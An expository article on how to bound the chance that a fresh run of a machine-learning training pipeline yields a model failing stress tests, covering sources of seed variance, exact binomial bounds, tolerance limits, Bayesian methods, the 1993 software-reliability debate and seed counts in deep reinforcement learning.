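# Testing a training pipeline across many runs: variance between seeds and bounds on the chance that a fresh run fails

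## What it means to make a claim about a training pipeline

A training pipeline is the whole process that produces a released machine-learning model: the code, the data, the search for good settings, the post-training (in language models, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main training), and any rule for choosing among checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. A run is one complete execution of the pipeline, and it produces one model. Because training involves random choices, two runs of the same pipeline usually produce different models. These models may score about equally on a standard test and still behave differently on particular kinds of input.

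The claim "this model fails 1% of our tests" is about one model, while "models that we train this way fail 1% of our tests" is about a population of models, most of which nobody has trained yet. Thorough testing of one model can support the first claim, but the second needs repeated runs and some way of reasoning from those runs to the next one.

Machine-learning researchers have drawn this distinction for decades. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) separates questions about a classifier (a function that assigns an input to a class) from questions about a learning algorithm (a procedure that builds classifiers from examples). In one of the paper's examples, a company that sells an instrument for sorting blood cells trains one classifier, builds it into the instrument, and needs to know how accurate that classifier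 is. In another, a company sells an e-mail program with a junk filter that relearns its rules from the messages each user flags. This company has a harder problem because it ships the learning algorithm, which builds the classifiers later on customers' machines. Any assurance the company gives therefore has to be about the algorithm.

Anyone who expects to retrain a model is in the position of the e-mail company. Evidence gathered on the old model carries over to the new one only if it was evidence about the pipeline. Someone who will only ever use one frozen model doesn't need a claim about the pipeline. Research findings raise a related problem. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) noted that most published results on large pretrained language models came from a small number of released checkpoints, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. If a researcher finds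 a bias in that one "artifact", the paper's term for a checkpoint, the bias may come from BERT's design or from the accidents of a single run, and studying that checkpoint alone can't show which.

### Where the differences between runs come from

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes in many small steps. During training, the software makes random choices with a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number, the seed. One program can use several seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) used separate seeds for the starting weights, the order of the data and the random alterations of the training images. When the alteration seed stayed fixed and the order seed changed, the network trained on the same altered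 images in a different order.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, both catalogued the sources of randomness in training. Between them they name seven:

- Initialisation: the weights need starting values, which the software draws from a probability distribution, often a bell curve centred on zero.
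- Data order: each training step uses a small batch of examples, and the software shuffles the training set to form the batches, either once or before every pass through the data.
- Dropout and similar devices: at each step the software sets some of the network's internal outputs to zero at random, which helps to keep the network from fitting its training examples too closely.
- Augmentation: the software alters the training examples at random, for example by flipping an image left to right, to stretch a limited data set further.
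- The draw of the data: the training set is a sample from a larger body of text, images or patient records, and another sample would have given another model.
- Hyperparameter search: hyperparameters are settings that training itself does not adjust, such as the size of each step. A search tries many values. The values it ends on depend on random exploration, on how the developer splits the data for the trials, and on arbitrary choices such as the spacing of a grid.
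- Arithmetic on parallel hardware: the same sum can come out slightly differently from one run to the next.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation between runs, because the model learns from outputs that it samples at random.

Hardware arithmetic can make two runs differ even when the developer has fixed the data, the hyperparameters and every seed. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel lanes. If the lanes add their parts to a shared total in whatever order they finish, that order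 can differ between runs, and so can the last digits of the total. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a series of large language models, identifies varying orders of addition as the typical cause of nondeterminism in training. Summers and Dinneen point out that developers cannot control this kind of randomness with a seed. They can only switch it off, which slows training.

The deterministic modes of common software provide determinism but not reproducibility. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), which describes a language model whose every training step outsiders can recompute exactly, distinguishes the two. A deterministic computation returns the same bits each time on the same machine in the same software environment, while a reproducible one, in the paper's strict sense, also returns the same bits on different hardware. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with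 Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the guarantee in PyTorch, a widely used training library, covers only one release on one platform. Fixing the seed does not remove the dependence on hardware, because a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU turn the same seed into three different sequences of random numbers, as *OPEN-1B* explains. With conventional data loaders, changing the number of machines working in parallel also changes the order of the batches.

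If a developer fixes every seed and makes all the arithmetic deterministic, each repetition gives the same model. This helps with debugging, which *DeepSeek-V4* gives as a main reason for the effort. But the developer learns no more about the pipeline from a thousand repetitions than from one. The choice of seed was arbitrary, and repeating the run doesn't show what models other seeds would have produced.

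### A distribution over models

Let ξ stand for all the random choices in a run taken together. A value of ξ fixes the model, and since ξ is random, the pipeline as a whole defines a probability distribution over models. Bouthillier and colleagues, whose notation this is, write a complete pipeline as

P(S) = Opt(S, HOpt(S)),

where S is the data available for training, HOpt is the procedure that searches for hyperparameters, and Opt is the training procedure that then uses them. Both steps are random. The formula makes it easy to see what a cheaper experiment leaves out: someone who searches once and then repeats only Opt with new seeds has held one source of variation still. A performance score, in this framework, is a single realisation of a random variable.

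The scores that matter here come from stress tests. An ordinary evaluation uses held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. A stress test evaluates a required behaviour that held-out accuracy does not measure. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds. A stratified test compares performance across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as noisier images. A contrastive test changes an input in a way that should not affect the output, then checks whether the output changes. The paper argues that differences between runs matter most on stress tests, because a pipeline can be underspecified, meaning that it can return many models with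 equal held-out scores but different behaviour elsewhere.

For one given model, the within-model failure rate θ is the share of stress-test items that the model fails. It varies from run to run, since the model does. The evaluator also chooses a threshold τ, the highest failure rate that is still tolerable. The run-level failure probability p is then the chance that a fresh run gives a model over the threshold:

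p = P(θ > τ).

An evaluator who tests n runs on m items each has n × m results. When the items are a sample from a larger set of possible inputs, a larger m gives a more precise estimate of each model's θ on the whole set. But p is a property of the distribution of models, and only a larger n gives more draws from that distribution.

No statistical method supplies τ. The evaluator has to judge how much failure the intended use can tolerate, and should do so before looking at the results. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Lehmann and Paromau (2026) similarly want minimum performance levels or limits on variability defined in advance for medicine, banking and the justice system.

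### Mean, spread and tail

A claim about a pipeline can concern the mean of θ over runs, its spread, or its tail, which is the part of the distribution above τ. Two pipelines can have the same mean but differ in spread and tail. For example, in hypothetical pipeline A, every model fails 1% of the items, while in hypothetical pipeline B, 99 models in 100 fail none and the remaining one fails all of them.

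| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of θ | 1% | 1% |
| Standard deviation of θ | 0 | about 10 percentage points |
| p with τ at 5% | 0 | 1% |
| p with τ at 0.5% | 100% | 1% |

For a fresh model and a random test item, the chance of failure is 1% in either pipeline. In A, every model fails 1% of the items, and a user might catch and correct these failures one at a time. In B, 1% of models fail every item and the rest fail none. Which pipeline is preferable depends on the use. If the threshold τ for a model's failure rate is 5%, A is safe and B carries a 1% risk. If τ is 0.5%, B is safer because every model from A exceeds the threshold, while B's risk is still 1%.

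The example also shows how testing a single model can mislead. An evaluator who tests one model from A on 1,000 items will count ten failures. An evaluator who tests one model from B the same way will, 99 times in 100, count none and reasonably conclude that this model is better. That conclusion is correct for the model tested, but it would be a mistake to extend it to the next model from B, even if the test had a million items instead of 1,000.

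The mean and standard deviation of the failure rate do not determine how often a model's failure rate exceeds τ. Suppose half the models from one pipeline fail 2% of the items and half fail 6%, while in a second pipeline four models in five fail 3% and the rest fail 8%. Both pipelines have a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With τ at 5%, p is 50% for the first pipeline and 20% for the second.

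Much of the statistical work on learning algorithms concerns the mean. Dietterich tests the hypothesis that two algorithms have the same probability of error when the training set and the test example are both drawn at random. That probability is an average over models, and by that standard A and B are equal. Sellam and colleagues also summarise a training procedure by its average performance over seeds, which suits their aim of finding out whether a change to the procedure helps in general. Lehmann and Paromau argue instead for quantiles, the values below which a given share of runs falls. Quantiles describe the tail directly, since p is at most 10% exactly when the 90% quantile of θ is no higher than τ. Rare outcomes are the hardest to learn about from a few runs, and statisticians in the 1930s worked out exact bounds for counts of failures that address this difficulty.

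### What has to stay the same

The probability p that a fresh run fails is defined only once we specify what the run repeats and what it draws again at random. If the seed is part of the code and the arithmetic is deterministic, the pipeline can produce only one model, so p is either 0 or 1. It can fall between 0 and 1 when the developer treats the seed as something that could have been different.

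Whether the training data are part of the procedure is less obvious, and the papers cited above disagree. Sellam and colleagues include them, so a repetition uses the same text with new starting weights and a new order. Bouthillier and colleagues treat the data set as a random sample and include its variation in the distribution. Both choices are valid. A hospital that will retrain on its own patients' records wants to know what happens when the data change, whereas a laboratory checking whether a finding depends on the particular initialisation may prefer to keep the data fixed. But the two choices define different distributions, so a value of p for one does not apply to the other.

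A run of the pipeline includes any step that selects among trained models. If a developer always trains five candidates and releases the one with the best held-out score, those five trainings make up one run. A claim about how often released models fail has to use the failure rate among the selected models, which can be higher or lower than the rate among all candidates.

The hardware and software environment also belongs in the specification. Bouthillier and colleagues found that results differed between GPU models and between PyTorch versions, so they restricted each task to particular machines and fixed the software versions. A developer who expects to change machines before the next training run would do better to vary the hardware among the test runs.

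Once the pipeline is specified, past runs are evidence about the next one if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. For three runs, the pattern fail, pass, pass must be as probable as pass, pass, fail. The new run could then have come anywhere in the series. Independent runs of an unchanged pipeline are exchangeable. Lehmann and Paromau make the stronger assumption that runs are independent draws from one distribution, which they consider justified when the seeds vary a single source of randomness and everything else is held fixed.

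Exchangeable runs need not be independent. Suppose a developer draws one data set at random and trains ten models on it, each with a new seed. If the data set is poor, all ten models perform worse, so their results are correlated, but their order still carries no information. An eleventh run on the same data would be exchangeable with the first ten, but a run on newly drawn data would not. The ten results could greatly overstate how well a model trained on new data would perform, even if they agree closely.

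Ordinary engineering work routinely breaks exchangeability. Someone fixes a bug after the fourth run or updates a driver, or the team sees the early models fail a stress test and adjusts the post-training until the later ones pass. The runs then come from several different pipelines, and pooling them gives a failure rate that applies to no single pipeline. Retraining for a new release usually involves deliberate changes as well, such as newer data or a larger network. The old runs, however many there are, then support a claim about the new model only with a further argument that the changes leave the distribution of θ the same or shift it in a known direction.

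## Bounding a failure rate by counting: from 1934 to the software-reliability debate

Suppose a developer keeps a pipeline fixed, trains n models with independent random choices, and finds that none of them exceeds the threshold τ. The observed failure rate is zero, but if n is only five, that doesn't show that p is zero. It is more useful to calculate the largest p that is still plausible given those runs. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general method in 1934 for the binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures in a fixed number of independent trials. When there are no failures, calculating the bound takes only one line of algebra.

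### A record with no failures

Each run passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The evaluator picks a small number α, by convention 5%, and finds the p at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

If the true p were any larger, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing n clean runs. Statisticians call this value a 95% upper confidence bound. The 95% describes how often the method works. If many developers used it, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true p. The 95% is not the probability that p lies below this particular bound, which can't be calculated without assuming how likely different values of p were before the runs.

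Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean runs needed to support a claim, n = ln α / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Claim about p | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Clean runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| at most 10% | 29 | 44 |
| at most 5% | 59 | 90 |
| at most 1% | 299 | 459 |
| at most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more runs, whereas dividing the bound on the failure rate by ten requires about ten times as many.

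The "rule of three" is a shortcut for 95% confidence. After n clean runs, p is at most about 3/n. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the equation becomes np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996. The shortcut always gives a slightly higher bound than the exact formula, so it errs on the safe side, but it is too crude to be useful with very few runs.

| Clean runs | Exact 95% upper bound on p | Rule of three |
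|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |

A pipeline that produces a bad model 45% of the time will still produce five good models in a row about one time in twenty. Someone who trains five models and finds nothing wrong with any of them can therefore rule out, at about 95% confidence, only failure rates above 45%.

### Records with some failures

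If k of the n runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the p at which k or fewer failures would have probability α. In symbols, it solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, with the sum running from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. With k = 0 only one term remains, and the equation reduces to the earlier one. One failure in ten runs gives an upper bound of 39%, and two give 51%.

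The same reasoning gives a lower bound, the p at which k or more failures would be improbable. The two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For one failure in ten runs, the interval is 0.3% to 44.5%. For ten clean runs, its upper end is 31%, compared with 26% for the one-sided bound, so anyone comparing two published "95%" figures has to check whether each is one-sided or two-sided.

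Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself. Most introductory textbooks use an approximation, the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If no run fails, the estimated standard error is zero, so the textbook interval shrinks to the single point p = 0 and suggests certainty after only three runs. The exact method usually can't achieve precisely 95% coverage because failures come in whole numbers, so it tends to give wider intervals than necessary.

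### The worst run as a bound

Counting passes and failures discards a lot of information. With τ at 5%, ten models that each fail 0.1% of the stress-test items give the same count as ten that each fail 4.9%. In 1941 Samuel Wilks showed how to use the measured values without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. His tolerance limits bound a stated share of a population with a stated confidence.

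In the one-sided case, let q be the value of θ that 95% of runs stay below. The highest θ among n runs is below q only if all n runs are, which has probability 0.95^n. This probability first drops below 5% at n = 59, so the highest θ among 59 runs is, with 95% confidence, an upper limit for at least 95% of all runs. The share of runs covered and the confidence in the limit can be chosen separately. The count of 59 matches the zero-failure table because the calculation is the same, but here the evaluator doesn't need to fix τ beforehand, because the method produces a limit on θ that anyone can compare with their own tolerance.

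One extreme run can make the worst value useless as a limit. An evaluator can plan to use the second-worst value instead, which requires 93 runs, or the third-worst, which requires 124. The same numbers of runs still support the claim that p is at most 5% after one or two failures, respectively. A two-sided tolerance interval, from the lowest observed θ to the highest, also needs 93 runs to contain 95% of the population with 95% confidence. With ten runs, the worst value bounds only 74% of runs at that confidence. Reinforcement-learning researchers later adopted tolerance intervals to describe how much learning agents vary.

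### Assuming a shape, or assuming none

Fewer runs are enough if θ is normally distributed across runs. The tolerance limit is then the sample mean plus K sample standard deviations. For 95% coverage, K would be 1.645 if the evaluator knew the true mean and standard deviation, but it has to be larger because both are estimated from the runs. To cover 95% of runs with 95% confidence, K is about 7.7 for three runs, 4.2 for five, 2.9 for ten and 2.4 for twenty.

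Suppose ten models have a mean θ of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The limit is then about 3.5%, and if τ is 5%, ten runs support a claim that would take 59 runs by counting. The normal-theory method needs fewer runs only because it assumes that θ is normally distributed. Now suppose that one model in ten fails 20% of the items and the rest behave as before. There is a 35% chance that ten runs will include none of the bad models. The evaluator will then still compute a limit of about 3.5%, although p is 10%. Checking the ten values for normality won't help, because they contain no sign of a second cluster. A normal-theory limit is reasonable when there is independent reason to think the outcomes form a single cluster. Rates near zero also tend to be skewed, since θ can't be negative.

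The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, from 1956, assumes nothing about the distribution's shape and covers the whole distribution at once. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2nε²), the share of the n observed runs at or below θ is within ε of the true share for every θ at once. Pascal Massart proved this sharper form, with the constant 2 in front, in 1990. For 95% confidence, ε is about 1.36/√n, which is 43 percentage points for 10 runs, 18 points for 59 runs and 14 points for 100 runs.

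The band is a poor way to study rare failures. After 59 clean runs, its upper bound on p is 18%, compared with 5% from the simple count, and lowering it to 5% takes 738 runs. But the evaluator can choose τ after seeing the results, because the guarantee holds for every threshold simultaneously. The band suits someone who wants to publish the whole distribution and let each reader pick a threshold.

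### The chance that the next run fails

A Bayesian analysis treats p as uncertain. It starts from a prior distribution, which expresses what the evaluator believed before the runs, and updates it with the results. The simplest prior is uniform, which makes every p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n clean runs, Bayes' theorem gives the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, whose mean, 1/(n + 2), is the probability that the next run fails. This is 20% after three clean runs, 14% after five, 8% after ten and 1.6% after 59.

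These figures are about a third of the upper bounds, or less, because they measure a different quantity. The number 1/(n + 2) averages over all the values that p might have, while the upper bound is the largest value that remains plausible. After 59 clean runs, most of the probability lies close to zero, which pulls the average down to 1.6%, but there is still a 5% chance that p exceeds 4.9%. Bayesian methods can also give an upper bound, which under a uniform prior equals the classical bound for one extra clean run. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on driving data and found exactly this difference of one trial.

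The average is the right number for someone who will train one more model. It can't be used as a fixed failure rate for a long series of retrainings, because the same unknown p applies to all of them. Under the uniform prior, m further runs all pass with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 59 clean runs, the next one passes with probability 98.4%, but the next 60 all pass with probability only one half.

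The prior has a lot of influence when runs are few. A uniform prior puts the chance of failure at one half before any run has taken place. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and 1. After ten clean runs, it gives the next run a 4.5% chance of failure, compared with 8.3% under the uniform prior. A related figure, the chance that the newest run is the worst so far, needs no prior. If n + 1 runs are exchangeable and no two have the same θ, this chance is 1/(n + 1), because each run is equally likely to be the worst. After 59 runs, it is 1/60 for the next run. A new worst value may or may not be above τ.

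### The argument of 1993

The engineers who brought these formulas into software testing had one finished program to assess, so each trial was an input or an hour of operation. Some of their targets were extreme, such as civil aviation's requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of flight. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no feasible amount of testing could establish a rate that low.

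Their main argument is that testing would take too long. If the allowed probability of failure in a ten-hour mission is 10⁻⁹, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy of the system until its first expected failure would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years. Even then, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

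Butler and Finelli then examined two ways to avoid the waiting time. One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They took a program from an earlier experiment, in which testers had cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08% by removing six bugs, and fitted a trend line to the logarithm of the rate. Reaching the target would mean removing 23 bugs. Even if the trend held that far, the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

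The other was redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in 10¹², so a very small failure rate looks feasible. But someone has to show that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 10⁵ hours, and joint failures happen once in 10⁷ hours rather than the roughly once in 10¹⁰ that independence would imply. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and the developers would conclude that the versions were independent. Confirming independence takes as much testing as confirming the reliability directly. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had also found evidence against independence when they ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and saw far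 more joint failures than it predicts.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. To claim a median of 10⁹ hours to the next failure, the observer therefore needs 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, unless they already had strong grounds for confidence.

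Littlewood and Strigini's most relevant argument for training pipelines is about whether a developer can trust a new program because the same methods have always produced good programs before. They treated each project as an independent trial with an unknown probability of success. After n successes in n projects, they put the probability that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the clean-run calculation with software projects in place of training runs. No organisation has completed enough projects with one method to avoid a considerable chance that the next one fails. They thought even this estimate was probably optimistic, since a new project is rarely similar enough to the old ones to count as another trial of the same thing. They found that using the weak conclusion from a good process record as the prior for a long clean test of the new program helps, but not dramatically.

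The argument does not rule out all statistical assurance. Butler and Finelli's own figures show that 16 days of testing could be enough to confirm the 10⁻⁹ target for a system that receives one input a month and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that others had credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, when their point had been that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence someone can gather. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests possible, and the doubt was now whether a test could detect a wrong answer. The same doubt applies to stress tests. If a stress test catches only half of the bad models, 59 clean runs show that p is at most about 10%, not 5%.

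Nobody asks for a run-level failure probability of 10⁻⁹, but repeated training still reaches the limit because each trial is a complete training run instead of a fraction of a second of computing. A claim that p is at most 0.1%, which would be modest in aviation, takes 2,995 runs.

### Adding evidence from outside the test

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either relax the reliability requirement or give up measuring it by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini allowed a third option in principle, which was to use strong evidence from before the test. But a Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, and nobody has evidence detailed enough to justify one. When the record contains few failures or none, a small change in the assumed prior can change the answer. Researchers at City, University of London, and elsewhere developed conservative Bayesian inference, which requires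 much less from the assessor. The assessor might state only "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below ε". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that least supports the reliability claim.

For a clean record and a claim that p is at most b, the least favourable prior is easy to describe. It puts all the favourable belief at ε, the worst value that the statement allows, and all the remaining belief just above b, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. If h is the prior confidence that p is at most ε, the guaranteed confidence after n clean trials is

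h(1 − ε)^n / [h(1 − ε)^n + (1 − h)(1 − b)^n].

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. A RAND Corporation study had calculated, using the classical count, that a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. With their method, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

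The same formula applies to training runs. Suppose a developer wants to show that p is at most 5% and has reason to think it is below 0.05%. If the developer starts with 90% confidence that p is below 0.05%, 15 clean runs give 95% confidence that p is at most 5%. Starting with 10% confidence, it takes 102. The classical count is 59. The difference between 15 and 102 comes entirely from how much confidence the developer can justify before training the first model. For the cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this justification might come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. A claim about how often training produces a bad model would need comparable outside support, which a general feeling that the method is sound would not provide.

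Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered an assessor who wants 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands (occasions on which it has to act). With a uniform prior, the assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst distribution within each range. The requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they drew the boundaries, so the first figure was low mostly because of the prior's exact shape. They also accept that for very high reliability the partial beliefs must still strongly influence the result. The 1993 argument therefore still holds for testing alone. The Bayesian reply shows how much prior confidence would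 be needed to make up the difference, but that confidence still has to be justified.

### When the counts are valid

All the counts from the zero-failure table onwards assume that runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what happens when an assessor is slightly unsure of this. In their model, a failure may make another failure more likely on the next test. At the extreme, every test comes out like the first, so a clean record of any length has probability 1 − p, and the thousandth success adds no evidence. They gave an assessor a 5% suspicion that results were positively correlated and another 5% that they were negatively correlated. The guaranteed confidence grew with each clean test at first, but it peaked and eventually fell towards zero, because after a very long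 clean record the more credible explanation is that the tests all come out alike. This is a worst case, and they report preliminary signs that the effect is much weaker when the assessor has some reason to believe that the software contains no faults.

Training runs that share a data set can be correlated in this way. If one data set in five produces only failed models and the rest produce only good ones, a developer who trains 59 models on a single data set has an 80% chance of seeing no failures, even though p for a run on newly drawn data is 20%.

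The system also has to stay unchanged, so a repair complicates the count. Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the old results, including the failure, and assume that the repair achieved nothing than to discard them and start again from zero. A repair can introduce new faults, and restarting the count ignores the evidence that the system has failed. Salako and Muhammad report that, in the example with 46 future demands and a uniform prior, keeping the old results means that one failure raises the total number of demands required from 4,602 to 9,229.

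A classical bound also requires the developer to fix the stopping rule in advance. Suppose a developer plans for 59 clean runs, sees one failure, continues to 93 runs, where one failure is allowed, sees another, and continues to 124, where two are allowed. Any one of these plans, if fixed in advance, would accept a pipeline with a 5% failure rate at most 5% of the time. A developer who moves to the next plan after seeing too many failures for the current one will accept that pipeline about 9% of the time. A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, provided the developer reports every run, but it doesn't offer the classical guarantee on the error rate.

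An evaluator may apply several stress tests to the same models. If all 59 models pass all ten tests, no correction is necessary, because the evaluator can count a run as failed if it fails any test and apply the bound to that combined failure rate. A correction is needed when the models pass some tests and fail others, and the evaluator makes claims about the ones they passed. If a pipeline's true p is 5% on each of ten independent tests, there is a 39% chance that all 59 runs will pass at least one of them by luck. The standard correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides α by the number of tests. With ten tests, α falls from 5% to 0.5% for each test, and the number of clean runs needed to show that p is at most 5% rises from 59 to 104. With a hundred tests, it rises to 149. The same models can be used for every test, so adding tests requires far fewer extra runs than tightening the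 bound on p.

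## Deep reinforcement learning and the statistics of few runs, 2017 to 2023

The software engineers of 1993 counted trials of one finished program, but results in deep reinforcement learning varied so much that its researchers were among the first in deep learning to count whole training runs. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, often a video game or a simulated robot, and receives rewards. The return is the total reward from one episode, such as one game. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the return. The agent's actions generate its training data, so a small early difference between two runs changes the data that each learns from afterwards.

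### Ten runs of one algorithm

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged body that earns reward for running. The runs differed only in their seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves, which plot return against training time, within each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, the standard test for a difference between two means, gave a p-value of 0.0016. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large when no real difference exists, and is unrelated to the failure probability p. Riashat Islam, Peter Henderson and two co-authors had shown the same effect a month earlier in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017).

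The demonstration shows that two averages of five runs can differ widely, but not how often they do. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and a sound test at the 5% level would flag about six of them by chance. The reported p-value also comes from tests over the whole course of training rather than the ten final scores, which makes it hard to interpret.

Published results in deep reinforcement learning often rested on only a few runs. Of seven earlier papers listed by Henderson and colleagues, four used three or five runs, one used between three and nine, and two reported only their best few. Reporting only the best runs overstates what the next run will achieve, unless the pipeline itself includes keeping the best of several runs.

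Results also depended on the code. Three public implementations of TRPO, with nominally the same network and settings, reached average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. Henderson and colleagues therefore asked researchers to publish every implementation detail, run many seeds and test differences for significance, but they did not recommend a particular number of seeds.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

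Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, approached that question with power analysis, a standard way to choose the size of an experiment. A comparison of two algorithms can report a difference that doesn't exist, with probability α, or miss a real one, with probability β. The number of runs also depends on how much each algorithm's results vary and on the effect size ε, the smallest difference in means that the researcher wants to detect. A standard approximation for the number of runs per algorithm is

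N ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / ε²,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations across runs, and the z values come from the normal distribution. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, another algorithm, on HalfCheetah. One version adds random noise to the agent's actions during training, and the other adds it to the network's weights. Five pilot runs of each gave mean returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference in means is 1,382. For α = 5% in a one-sided test and β = 20%, the z values are 1.645 and 0.842, so

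N ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (1,341² + 990²) / 1,382² ≈ 9.

Their fuller calculation, which uses the t-distribution because the standard deviations are themselves estimates, gives a 51% chance of missing such a difference with five runs of each version and 19% with ten. They then trained each version ten times and found a significant difference. Their test was one-sided, meaning that it looked for an advantage in one direction only. If they had not known which version to expect to win, the same method would have required 13 runs of each.

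The calculation relies on standard deviations estimated from the pilot runs, and these estimates can be inaccurate. In the larger experiment the standard deviations were 1,086 and 1,454, and the version that had varied less in the pilot now varied more. Colas and colleagues used simulated normal data to show how such errors can affect the planned number of runs. If the true standard deviation is 1, a researcher who estimates it as 0.6 from five pilot runs and wants to detect a difference of 0.9 will plan seven runs when 17 are necessary. Colas and colleagues recommended at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula prescribes.

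Colas and colleagues also measured how often a test finds a difference between an algorithm and itself. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and compared them. With five runs in each group, Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, found a false difference slightly more than 5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates how much the mean varies by repeatedly resampling the observed runs with replacement, did so about 10% of the time. They advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. The striking split of 2017 was therefore not typical of five-run groups compared with a suitable test. In their DDPG example, a test with five runs was far more likely to miss a real difference than to find a false one.

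Power analysis of this kind is designed to compare mean performance. Ten runs may be enough to show which algorithm is better on average, but they are too few to estimate well how often either one fails. If all ten runs of the better algorithm are acceptable, the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is still 26%.

### Measures of spread, risk and typical performance

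Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed reporting variation directly. For dispersion across runs they used the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They preferred it to the standard deviation because results during training are often bimodal, with some runs still near their starting level and others near their final one. For risk they borrowed conditional value at risk (CVaR) from finance. For a continuous score X where higher is better,

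CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)],

where VaR_α is the score that a share α of runs fall below. CVaR is thus the average score of the worst share α of runs. For a failure rate, where higher is worse, the average is over the highest values instead.

In the earlier hypothetical example, every model from pipeline A fails 1% of the items, while one model in 100 from pipeline B fails them all. The interquartile range is zero for both, because it leaves out the outer quarters of the distribution. CVaR, here the average failure rate over the worst 10% of runs, is 1% for A and 10% for B, so it does distinguish their tails. But it combines how often runs go wrong with how badly, so it doesn't give p by itself.

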